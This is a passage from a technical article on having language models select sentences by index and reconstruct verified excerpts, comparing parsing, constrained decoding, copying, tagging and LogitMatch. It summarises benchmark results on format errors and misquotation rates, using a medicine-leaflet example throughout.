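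The options in that test were mostly short answers or categories, but *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) found the same tendency with sentences. When asked which sentences a reader needs to answer a comprehension question, GPT-4o and Gemma2-27B selected fewer than human experts did, often only one. Recall was consistently lower than precision.

### How many to ask for

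The wording of the request affects how many units a model selects. Xu and colleagues tried several prompts on three models. Telling the models exactly how many options were correct raised the share of fully correct answers from 33.0% to 54.0%. Giving them the average number of correct options across the whole test instead lowered it to 27.3%.

Asking the model for a fixed number of sentences makes most sense when the task sets that number, as in a five-sentence summary. In other tasks, the number of relevant sentences is rarely known in advance, so a fixed number can make the model add irrelevant sentences or leave out relevant ones. Asking for "all relevant sentences" avoids this, but the model may still stop too soon. A maximum or minimum, as in the clinical system SafeLLM, leaves the model some freedom over how many sentences to select.

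Another option is to ask for one unit at a time. In Xu and colleagues' Choice Funnel method, the model picks the best option, the program removes it from the list, and the model picks again. After the first pick, the program adds the option "None of the above", and the process ends when the model chooses it or when a probability threshold is reached. With this method, Qwen2.5-14B answered 27.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 25.6% when it answered yes or no for each option separately. The method needed 6,005 runs of the model instead of 15,517. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

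A "none" answer is useful in ordinary prompts too. The leaflet has no sentence about pregnancy, but if asked about it, a model that has to return at least one index might choose the sentence on dizziness. A fixed word such as "none" also lets the program distinguish a deliberate answer from an empty or broken one. Models can use this option well when the task is clear. In McCammon's test on ten transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95–100% of the quotations that were not there. Deciding that no sentence answers a question is harder than noticing that a quotation is missing, so this rate may not hold for other requests.

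### Reasoning before the list

A model can also work through the text before it gives its indices. Wang and colleagues tested this in their multi-problem study by having the models classify ten texts before listing the indices, with one worked example in the prompt. The table shows the percentage accuracy for four of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Classifying each text | Indices for all classes in one answer | With reasoning first | Indices for one class per prompt | With reasoning first |
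|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 66.3 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.4 | 72.9 | 79.2 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.4 | 65.1 | 58.4 | 47.4 | 38.7 |
| All seven models | 74.3 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 45.5 | 48.6 |

Reasoning produced a small average gain, but for GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, the two strongest models, it almost eliminated the performance gap between classifying texts and listing the indices for all classes. Mixtral did worse with reasoning.

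Newer models that can reason before answering often gain more. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) asked models which of two sentences described a situation, such as someone quitting a job, and also offered "both" and "neither" as answers. On the English questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 81.1% to 95.5% and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 96.1% to 98.6%. The smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, did worse with reasoning. In McCammon's timestamp test, reasoning raised accuracy from about 37% to 72–77% with the worst layout, and from about 89% to 95–96% with the best. The reasoning typically took 600–850 extra tokens.

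But reasoning doesn't remove the other biases. Lin and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on long lists, but accuracy still fell as the lists grew, and the preference for early candidates remained. A more methodical procedure doesn't always help either. When Xu and colleagues prompted their three models to examine every option individually, the models chose even fewer options, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 33.0% to 30.5%.

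If the model reasons before giving its final list, the program needs a clear marker for where the list starts. Otherwise it might also retrieve sentences that the model mentioned only to reject.

### Ranges or single numbers

A range such as "12–40" is much shorter than 29 separate numbers, and it leaves less room for patterns like LaMSUM's. It also keeps a passage whole. McCammon describes how GPT-5, when it had to return the last three sentences of a speech, wrote out three real sentences but skipped two between them. With a range, the program would have included the two skipped sentences.

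A range works poorly when the evidence is scattered. If the relevant sentences are 3 and 40, the range "3–40" includes 36 others. A wrong endpoint can also cause a larger error than a wrong number in a list. If a model writes 12–60 instead of 12–40, it adds 20 unwanted sentences.

There seems to be no direct comparison of the two formats. McCammon's test comes closest, because the models gave the start of the first sentence and the end of the last, which amounts to a range. They did best on passages of two to five sentences and worse on those of one or ten, so short ranges don't seem harder than single sentences. But the models already had the words of the passage and only needed to locate it, whereas in most selection tasks they must also decide where the relevant part begins and ends. A prompt can allow both formats, as in "2–3, 7", and the program can expand each range before the lookup.

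## Checking the indices and restoring the text

The model's answer reaches the program as ordinary text, such as "2, 3, 9", and may contain mistakes. The program turns it into passages in six steps:

1. Parse the answer, which means finding the list and reading the numbers and ranges in it.
2. Expand the ranges, so that "2–4" becomes 2, 3 and 4.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Reject invalid indices, which match no unit in the document.
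5. Look up the stored text of each remaining unit.
6. Put the units in document order.

Suppose the model answers the question about the maximum dose with "2, 3, 9". The leaflet has six sentences, so step 4 rejects 9, and the patient reads "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day. This limit does not apply to patients under specialist care." The answer "3, 2, 2" would produce the same excerpt. The order matters because "This limit" would be confusing before the sentence that states the limit.

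The program should check both ends of a range before expanding it, because expanding "2–9000000000" could use up the computer's memory. If the model returns "5–9" when sentences 5 and 6 exist but 9 doesn't, it is safer to treat the whole range as an error than to keep 5 and 6, because the model evidently got one end wrong and may have got the other wrong too.

### Reading the list

Parsing the indices can go wrong without warning. Suppose the model writes "Sentence 2 gives the limit, which is twice the usual 5 mg." A program that collects every number in the answer would find 2 and 5, and would show the patient sentence 5, the advice about calling the clinic, along with sentence 2.

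*SortBench* (2025), a test in which models sort lists, needed fifteen custom parsers for answers that weren't valid lists. The most common fault was a missing closing bracket, and models also added explanations after the list. DeepSeek-r1 sometimes put each item on its own line and numbered the lines. If a model did this with indices, "2, 3" would become "1. 2" and "2. 3", and a parser that read every number as an index would add sentence 1 to the excerpt.

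A model asked for JSON, a standard format for structured data, can still format its answer wrongly. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described the required JSON in the prompt and tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation. In 681 of these, the model had wrapped the JSON in the marks used to display code, but removing the marks fixed only 48% of them. The rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit, that didn't appear in the first error message. The required formats were much more complex than a list of numbers, but the results show why a program should validate an answer again after cleaning it up. If the list still isn't where the prompt told the model to put it, the program should report an error rather than guess.

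### The guarantee and its conditions

Let the stored units be s_1, …, s_n, and let *o* be any output from the model. Parsing and expanding *o* gives a finite set of whole numbers, P(o), which may be empty. The program keeps the valid ones,

K = P(o) ∩ {1, …, n},

and returns the units s_i for every *i* in K, in increasing order of *i*. Every *i* in K lies between 1 and *n*, so every returned unit belongs to the document.

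The proof assumes nothing about the model. It holds for a weak model, for one that picks numbers at random, and for one that obeys malicious instructions hidden in the document. It does assume three things about the program and its data:

- **Correct extraction.** If scanning software misreads 10 mg as 70 mg, the lookup will return 70 mg.
- **An unchanged document.** The stored units must come from the version that the reader believes the excerpt is quoting.
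- **An exact lookup.** Many programming languages count list items from 0, so a program that asks for item 2 gets sentence 3. Since sentence 3 is genuine too, nothing looks wrong.

The guarantee doesn't cover relevance, completeness or truth. If the model answers the question about the maximum dose with "6", the guarantee still holds, but the patient reads "Store below 25°C." If the printed leaflet gives the wrong dose, the excerpt will too. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the model writes alongside the excerpt, such as a heading or a summary.

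### Valid but wrong

If units are numbered 1 to 100 and a model selects unit 12 but writes 13, the index is still valid. The check can only reject numbers outside the range, such as 112. Slips to a neighbouring unit, which were common in McCammon's transcript test, are therefore the hardest to notice.

When labels are sparse, as random strings are, a program can catch most invented labels, but not a real label copied from the wrong unit. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to terms in hospital discharge summaries. The codes are long numbers with a check digit, which a program can recompute from the other digits to detect typing errors. When the models wrote codes from memory, 11–19% of the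 codes didn't exist. When the models instead chose from five candidates that a program listed for each term, at most 0.003% didn't exist, but precision was only 16–20%, meaning that most of the codes were wrong.

Some of these errors may not come from the models' choices. The right code may have been missing from the five candidates, and the reference answers came partly from commercial software, which Born and colleagues admit biases the scores towards their own company's product. Even so, the result shows that a near-perfect rate of valid labels is very little evidence that the labels are right.

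### VeriTrail and the cost of silent discarding

A program can detect an invalid index, and the simplest response is to drop it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) does this when checking AI-generated text against its sources. The system breaks the text into separate claims. For each claim, a program splits the source material into sentences and gives each one an ID. A model then returns the IDs of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim is true or false, along with a summary of what they say. The program discards any ID that matches no sentence and looks up the rest. As the paper points out, the sentences in the evidence trail therefore can't be hallucinated. The summary could still contain hallucinations, and the system sometimes uses it in place of the full source text when it judges the claim.

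When a program discards an ID that doesn't exist, it also loses any sentence the model meant to select. If the model selects no sentences for a claim, VeriTrail labels the claim "Not Fully Supported" without asking the model for a verdict. The program will presumably do the same if the only supporting sentence has the ID 41 and the model writes an invalid ID instead, so a true claim will look unsupported. Metropolitansky and Larson reduce the risk of missed evidence in general. The texts they check often come from a chain of summaries. After a "Not Fully Supported" verdict, the system goes back to the sources of every text it has just searched, including those that yielded no evidence, unless it has already reached the original documents or its limit on consecutive negative verdicts. This gives it another chance to find support for the claim.

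If the model should return "2, 3" for the leaflet but returns "2, 9", the program rejects the 9 and the patient sees only "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day." The excerpt still contains only text from the leaflet, but it omits the exception for patients under specialist care. A program that rejects an index should therefore record the error and either query the model again or warn the reader that the excerpt may be incomplete.

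### How often models return bad lists

The best counts of index errors come from listwise reranking, in which a model receives numbered passages from a search and returns all the numbers, most relevant first. Each number should appear exactly once, so a program can count repeats and omissions. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), ChatGPT repeated 14 passage numbers over 97 queries. An older model, text-davinci-003, left out 280 passages in total, while GPT-4 left out one. In *RankZephyr* (2023), most of GPT-4's malformed answers were refusals to rank the passages.

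A recent open model still makes many such errors when the lists are long. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a photo of a person and a set of numbered candidate photos. The model had to return all the numbers, starting with the photo most likely to show the same person. If the list was invalid, the program sent the model the reason and prompted it again, up to twice. The table gives the results for the test series with the most errors at 40 candidates.

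| Candidates | Invalid at first, then corrected | Still invalid after two more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 32.0% | 2.6% |

In one series with 40 candidates, more than a third of first answers were invalid, but asking again fixed most of them. In the other seven series, the share of corrected answers at 40 candidates ranged from 4.7% to 22.7%. Models also differ in how reliably they follow the format. With six candidates, Qwen3.6-27B needed correction in 0.2% of cases and the related Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 6.8%.

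These rates probably overstate the problem for index selection. A ranking of 40 items is invalid if the model repeats or omits a single number, whereas a selection may contain only two or three numbers, and repeats do no harm. But a program can't detect when the model has wrongly omitted a sentence, because a selection is meant to leave some sentences out.

Careless error handling can create the same ambiguity in rankings. *Likert or Not* (2025) retries a failed request up to three times, then gives any missing document the lowest rank and a relevance score of zero, so an omitted document looks like one the model rated irrelevant. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for reranking, at least lets developers count the answers that have the wrong format, repeat a document or leave one out.

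### Blocking invalid indices in advance

With constrained decoding, the model can't write an invalid index in the first place. At each step, the system sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as

p_constrained(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ∝ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) × 1[x_t is valid],

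where the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model has written "2, " and gives 9 a probability of 50%, 3 a probability of 30% and 4 a probability of 20%. The leaflet has no sentence 9, so the system blocks that number. The probabilities of 3 and 4 then rise to 60% and 40%. The right answer is now twice as likely, but so is a wrong answer that no check can detect. Without the constraint, the program would have rejected the 9 and could have asked again. Repeating the same prompt until the answer was valid would give the same 60–40 split, but the program would have a record of the error and could tell the model why its answer had failed.

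Blocking can also cut a number short. In a document of 100 units, a model that writes one digit at a time and would otherwise write 112 can write 11, but not the final 2. If it stops there, the program displays unit 11, even if the model would not otherwise have selected it.

Commercial services often don't let developers block tokens directly, but some accept a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. citeformer, a software library for adding citations to generated text, uses both methods. It blocks tokens when the model runs on the developer's own computer. With OpenAI's models, it sends a schema that lists the whole numbers from 1 to the number of sources as the only permitted values. According to citeformer's documentation, OpenAI's service rejects any response that contains another number.

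The program should still run its own checks. Verma notes that services differ in which schema features they support, and that a schema can't compare one field with another. For example, it can require both ends of a range to lie between 1 and 100, but it can't require the start to come before the end.

Dripper, the web-page cleaner, constrains its small model to write block labels in a fixed pattern. The model can write them in JSON, as in `{"1": "main", "2": "other"}`, or in a compact form, as in `1main2other`. For the question about the maximum dose, the leaflet's compact output would be `1other2main3main4other5other6other`. The fixed pattern also stops the model from repeating itself in a loop, a common failure in small models.

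Liu and colleagues measured the effect on their test pages:

| Output format | Constraint | Time (seconds) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | No | 3,301 | 0.8772 |
| Compact | No | 2,158 | 0.8726 |
| Compact | Yes | 2,530 | 0.8779 |

The constraint made the compact format about 17% slower and raised F1 by only half a percentage point, but this model had already learned the format from nearly a million training pages. The constraint helped more when there was less training data.

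Rankings also need a rule against repeats. *DiffuRank* (2026) uses diffusion language models, which can fill several places at once and may therefore put the same document in two of them. It avoids this by treating the ranking as an assignment problem, in which each document gets exactly one place.

### Whether a fixed format harms the choice

A strict format could make the model choose worse sentences, because it has to work out the answer and follow the format at the same time. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, science and logic problems, so it applies only indirectly to selecting sentences.

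Lee and colleagues tested six open models on three sets of problems with four output formats, with and without constrained decoding. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of the 144 combinations and raised it in 4. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format but decoding did not enforce it.

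In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a much larger effect on hard mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had shown no loss in the tests by Lee and colleagues, fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it answered in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 only fell from 89.3% to 88.7%. The prompts may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Fan asked for a long JSON answer with separate fields for the known values, the approach and each step, and many of Haiku's answers reached the length limit before they were finished. But the limit wasn't the only cause, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when the limit was four times as high. On easy problems, no format had a significant effect on any model.

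A list of indices is far shorter than these JSON answers, so length is unlikely to be a problem. The greater risk is that the format leaves no room for reasoning. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems when it could answer freely, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer directly through a function call, a structured message to another program. A schema that permits only a list of numbers is just as restrictive.

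The remedy is to let the model reason first and apply the format afterwards. When Fan did this, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about 87%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the loss, either by having the model format its finished answer in a second step or by using models that reason before they answer. *CRANE* (2025) does both stages in a single response, constraining only the formal parts, and reports improvements of up to 10% on tests of symbolic reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) takes a similar approach but questions CRANE's figures, because CRANE's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was much lower than earlier results for similar models would suggest.

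A schema for index selection can include a free-text field for reasoning, followed by a field for the indices. If the indices come first, the reasoning can only justify a selection the model has already made.

### Asking for a few words as well

Another way to catch wrong indices is to ask the model to quote a few words from the unit with each index. The program looks up the unit and accepts the index only if the words match.

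In *LMDX*, Perot, Kang and colleagues (2023) used this check when extracting details such as dates and amounts from forms and receipts. They labelled each line of the document with its position on the page. One line, for example, read `14086 29|09`, where 29 and 09 were its horizontal and vertical coordinates on a scale of 100. When asked for the contract number, the model returned the value, 14086, and the label. The program then found the line with that label and checked that it contained exactly "14086". If the label didn't exist or the text didn't match, the program discarded the value.

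On two datasets, at most 0.59% of the model's answers contained text that was missing from the line they cited, and at most 0.27% were invalid JSON. The system took 16 answers for each part of a document and chose the most common value, so an occasional failure had little effect, and none of the documents failed completely.

But a value could pass the check with the wrong label. Before the models had trained on a given type of form, they gave the correct line for only 88–94% of the values they had extracted correctly. The rest also passed, probably because the same date or amount appeared on several lines. Perot and colleagues also note that if the text appears twice on the same line, the system can't tell which occurrence the model extracted.

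Sentence indices have the same weakness. If the model returns index 5 with the word "day", the check passes because sentence 5 of the leaflet contains "two days". But the word may have come from sentence 2, which contains "in a day". Asking for the sentence's opening words is safer. If the model copies the opening of sentence 3 but gives the wrong index, writing "4: This limit does not", the check fails because sentence 4 begins "The tablets may cause". In documents where many sentences begin the same way, the program can also check that the quoted words match only one sentence.

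Having the model copy a few words with each index brings back a little of the copying that index selection avoids, but the reader never sees those words. If the model corrects a typing error in them, the program may reject a correct index, but it won't display a misquotation. Ignoring differences in capitals and spacing would prevent some of these mistaken rejections. When the words don't match, the program can't determine whether the index or the words are wrong, so it should ask the model again, even if the words exactly match another sentence.

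The check catches mistakes in writing the label but can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong sentence. If a model wrongly selects sentence 6 as the answer, it will return "6: Store below 25°C", and the number and text will match.

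## Copying, tagging and indexing compared

Checking a few quoted words against the passage at each index already involves matching the model's text to the source. Some systems use no indices and rely on matching alone. The model copies out each passage it selects, and a program searches the document for the copy. Two other methods also tie a selection to its source. In tagging, the model repeats the whole document and puts markers around the parts it selects. In constrained copying, the system blocks every token that would make the copy differ from the document.

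All three can select a phrase or a single word. Sentence indices can't, and numbering every word makes the prompt much longer.

### Copying and then searching

Suppose the model answers the question about the maximum dose by copying "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day." The program finds these words in sentence 2 of the leaflet. If it then displays the stored sentence instead of the model's copy, it protects the patient from misquotation as effectively as an index lookup would. If it displays the copy, the patient has that protection only when the copy matches the source exactly.

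An exact search fails if the model changes even one character, for example by typing a straight quotation mark where the document has a curly one or by correcting a spelling mistake. Many programs therefore use fuzzy matching, which accepts the closest passage in the document if it is similar enough.

Amar and colleagues' program first searches the document for an exact match to the copy, ignoring capitals. If there is none, it counts the words and punctuation marks it would have to add, remove or replace to turn the copy into a passage from the document. It allows changes of up to 15% of the copy's length, with a maximum of 10. If several passages qualify, it takes the closest one, and the earliest if they tie. If none qualifies, it discards the copy. Raising the limits made the search much slower and improved the results little or not at all.

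This rule can let the program correct a misquotation. Sentence 2 of the leaflet has nine words and punctuation marks, and 15% of nine is 1.35, so the program allows one change. If the model writes 20 mg instead of 10 mg, the program still finds sentence 2 and can show the patient the correct dose.

The program can also pick the wrong passage. A leaflet might say "Adults should not exceed 10 mg in a day" and, further down, "Children should not exceed 5 mg in a day". If the model writes "Adults should not exceed 5 mg in a day", that differs from each sentence by one word. The program picks the adults' sentence because it comes first, although the model may have been copying the children's. For medicines or contracts, it would be safer to treat a tie as an error and to reject any match in which a number or the word "not" differs.

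Amar and colleagues prefer copying with fuzzy matching because they wanted one method for many tasks. Sentence indices suit only the three of their six tasks that require whole sentences. The other three require phrases, and in one of these a selected span can be a single word. Repeating the whole text with labels becomes too expensive as documents grow, and constrained copying needs more control over the model than commercial services offer. Copying with fuzzy matching works with any model that can follow the instruction.

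Copying may work poorly for large selections, because models tend to stop early. In one of the six tasks, the model had to find every sentence about a given aspect of a news topic, and the right answer averaged 955 tokens. Nine models selected 636 more tokens on average when they received one document at a time instead of all of them together, and their scores rose by 22.2 points. On medical abstracts, where the right answer averaged 47 tokens, the same change raised scores by 0.6 points. Indices would shorten only the output, whereas reading one document at a time also shortens the input, so the test doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from having to write out long passages.

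### Identical passages

A copy can't show which of several identical passages the model selected. A longer leaflet might print "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day" once under "Adults" and again under "Patients with kidney disease". The excerpt would be the same in either case, so a program couldn't use it alone to determine which passage to highlight on the page or which following sentence to display.

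When a passage appears more than once in the source, some systems ask the model to add an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second appearance. This requires the model to count, which it does badly. Index selection avoids this problem because each sentence has its own label, even when two sentences are identical.

Tagging marks the place as well as the words, so it distinguishes repeated passages too, provided that the model reproduces the document accurately.

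### Tagging the whole text

A tagged answer to the question about the maximum dose would repeat all six sentences of the leaflet, with a tag such as `<answer>` before sentence 2 and `</answer>` after sentence 3. The program removes the tags and compares the remaining text with the original. If they match exactly, every tag has an exact position in the source.

If the tagged copy differs from the original text, the program has to work out where each tag belongs in the original. Semin and colleagues estimate the position from the length of the text before the tag. If the tagged words aren't there, their program searches the whole document and takes the occurrence nearest to the estimate. This recovers many selections that a strict comparison would reject, but without the certainty of an exact match.

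Tagging gives the model many chances to make a copying error, because the model has to write out the whole document. A shorter variant outputs only one label per word, but a single missing label then shifts all the later ones. Dripper, the web-page cleaner, avoids this by writing each block's number next to its label.

### Constrained copying: LogitMatch

Semin and colleagues developed LogitMatch, a form of constrained copying. The model writes its answer as JSON, with a separate text field for each selected passage. Outside these fields, the model can write freely. Within a field, the system restricts the first token to those that occur in the document, and each later token to either the document's next token or the quotation mark that closes the field. Every completed passage is therefore a continuous stretch of the source.

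A model may divide a word into tokens differently when writing it than when reading it. It might read "Hello" as one token but write "Hel" and then "lo". LogitMatch therefore permits any next token that matches the start of the remaining text.

For example, one dataset puts spaces around hyphens, as in the place name "Saint - Gaudens". Llama-3.3-70B copied the name as "Saint-Gaudens", which the search could not find. With LogitMatch, the model kept the spaces.

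Like blocking invalid indices, the constraint can turn a detectable error into a genuine but wrong passage. Suppose someone asks the model for the leaflet's warnings, and it starts to write the invented sentence "Do not drink alcohol while taking these tablets". After "Do not", the constraint permits only "exceed", so the model must either copy the dose limit or stop at "Do not".

LogitMatch also lets a passage begin or end anywhere, so a copied passage can reverse the meaning of its source. "Exceed 10 mg in a day" is a continuous stretch of sentence 2 apart from its capital letter, but it means the opposite of the full sentence. Any method that selects phrases can produce this error. Sentence indices avoid it unless the splitter has cut a sentence in the wrong place.

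LogitMatch doesn't distinguish identical passages either. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5-mini.

### Testing the methods on short spans

In January 2026, Semin and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these methods. They gave models four tasks:

- marking the names of people, organisations and places in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
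- marking grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- marking errors in 867 translations from English into nine languages
- finding word patterns in 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words

The last task was invented to test repeated passages. A typical request was to find every word followed by "dry" but not preceded by "house".

The models were Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5-mini. Each of the four open models ran five times with every method, and the main tests had reasoning switched off where possible. The score was character-level F1, and a span counted as correct only if the model also gave it the right category, such as "person".

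The study tested two kinds of index. In the first, the model had to give the character positions where a span starts and ends, with no numbers in the text. In the second, the program wrote each word's starting character position in front of the word, so the start of the leaflet's dose limit would become `0::Do 3::not 7::exceed 14::10 17::mg`.

The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B first and GPT-5-mini second.

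| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 73.3 / 74.3 | 27.2 / 37.4 | 10.2 / 12.2 | 40.2 / 73.0 |
| Character positions, no visible numbers | 19.1 / 38.3 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 34.1 / 48.8 |
| Character positions, visible numbers | 33.7 / 78.9 | 11.0 / 27.1 | 7.5 / 11.3 | 45.4 / 83.2 |
| Copying and matching | 74.1 / 79.0 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 11.4 / 12.1 | 42.8 / 48.4 |
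| Copying with occurrence number | 73.0 / 79.5 | 15.4 / 26.7 | 11.9 / 12.3 | 70.1 / 76.4 |
| LogitMatch | 73.3 / – | 17.4 / – | 11.2 / – | 40.1 / – |
| LogitMatch with occurrence number | 72.4 / – | 21.3 / – | 11.8 / – | 68.6 / – |

Without visible numbers, indexing did badly on every task. The models often gave positions in the middle of a word or beyond the end of the text. Semin and colleagues report that visible numbers improved results on names by 24 to 52 percentage points. The detailed results show gains of about 42 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 41 for GPT-5-mini, but only about 15 for Qwen3-8B.

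Even with visible numbers, indexing usually scored lower than the best alternative. On names, Llama-3.3-70B scored 70.0 with indexing and 82.8 with tagging, and indexing trailed by about 40 points with Qwen3-8B. On grammar, tagging beat indexing with every model, though only by 52.9 to 48.3 with Gemma-4-31B. The exceptions were names with GPT-5-mini, where indexing almost equalled copying, and the pattern task, where indexing beat tagging with Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B (70.1 to 53.1), Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini. On translation errors, all the methods scored so low that the differences mean little.

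Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers may disturb the model's reading, but they didn't test this separately. Another possible cause is the arithmetic the model still has to do. To select "10 mg" in the example above, the model must answer `[14:19]`, because the range ends just after the last character. Only the 14 is visible, so the model has to work out the 19 from the length of "mg" or the position of the next word.

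The results with reasoning fit that second explanation. When Qwen3-8B could reason first, its score with visible numbers rose from 33.7 to 78.5 on names and from 45.4 to 93.5 on patterns, where it beat every other method. The numbers were still in the text, so they can't have made it unreadable. On names, tagging with reasoning scored higher, at 84.3. When reasoning, however, the model sometimes listed the characters one by one and reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering.

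LogitMatch had mixed results. Among the versions with occurrence numbers, it raised the grammar scores of three of the four open models by about 6 points and left Llama-3.3-70B's almost unchanged. On names, only Gemma-4-31B gained, by 1.6 points, while the other three lost between 0.6 and 3.1, although Semin and colleagues say that LogitMatch improved these results as well. Occurrence numbers added roughly 25 to 40 points for most models on the pattern task, but brought no clear benefit where repeated spans were rare.

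Tagging was the most consistent method overall. According to the paper, it may have had an advantage on the name and grammar tasks because the models have probably seen a lot of tagged training data for them.

These results don't show which method works best for selecting sentences. The spans in the test averaged 9 characters for names, 4 for grammatical errors, 14 for translation errors and 6 for patterns, and the texts averaged between 112 and 867 characters. Indexing should be easier with sentences than it was in this test, because a program adds one number every 20 or 30 tokens instead of one before each word, and the model only has to repeat that number. But sentence selection usually involves much longer documents, which bring other problems, such as the neglect of later passages.

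### How often models misquote

The case for index selection depends partly on how often copying goes wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured this on 14 models in September 2026. They used four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions that the guidelines answer. A program retrieved the relevant sections once, so every model read the same text. The researchers told each model to answer in short prose and attach a verbatim quotation and its section number to every clinical claim. Eleven models attached a quotation, accurate or not, to more than 90% of their claims, but GPT-4.1-mini did so for only about half.

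The program looked for each of the 10,512 quotations in the section the model had named. It counted a quotation as exact only if every character matched, but it also accepted quotations that differed in capitals, spacing, dashes, quotation marks, reference numbers and list or table formatting. It accepted quotations with an ellipsis if their parts appeared in the right order. The table shows ten of the 14 models.

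| Model | Quotations | Exact | Exact or accepted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 676 | 88.5% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
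| GLM-4.7-Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% | 33.8% |

The best models now copy short passages almost perfectly, at least when the text is clean and they can reason first. Gemini 3.8 Flash made no detectable error in 682 quotations. But most quotations were about one or two sentences long, so the results provide little evidence about copying whole pages. The three weakest models were all small ones, which developers often choose for high-volume work because they cost less.

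The "not found" column probably overstates misquotation. The program searched only the section that the model had named, so it also rejected genuine quotations with the wrong section number. But the rule for ellipses could let a serious distortion through. In the leaflet, it would accept "Do not exceed 10 mg in a day … apply to patients under specialist care" because both parts appear in the right order, even though the missing words include the "not" that exempts those patients from the limit.

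Accurate quotations often failed to support the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and the purpose, not when to start. GPT-5-mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the quotations supported the claims. It agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases, although both annotators were among the paper's authors.

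The missing evidence was usually in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections, it found enough additional text to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. So Claude Opus 5 had mostly drawn on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. Indices might make it easier to include the extra sentences, but the model would still have to select them.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, from October 2025, is sometimes relevant to the same question, but it measures how much of an answer's wording comes from the source. The researchers first compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that models that copied more hallucinated less. With only six models, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The researchers then trained small models to prefer answers that reuse the source's wording, starting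 from 365 questions with their source texts.

They measured copying by coverage and density. An algorithm first finds the fragments of the answer that also occur in the source, making each as long as possible. Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that fall inside these fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer, which gives longer fragments more weight.

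With Llama-3-8B, ordinary prompting produced answers with a median coverage of 0.552 and a density of 2.7. The new training raised these figures to 0.844 and 10.5. CoCoLex, a separate method that steers the model towards copying while it writes, reached 0.989 and 50.1.

A misquotation can still have high coverage. Suppose a model drops "not" from sentence 3 of the leaflet and writes "This limit does apply to patients under specialist care." Every word occurs in the source, so coverage is 1, but density falls. If we count the full stop as a word, the exact sentence is a single fragment of 11, for a density of 11² ÷ 11 = 11. Without "not", it becomes fragments of 3 and 7, for a density of (3² + 7²) ÷ 10 = 5.8. However, an accurate answer made of short quotations could also have a low density.

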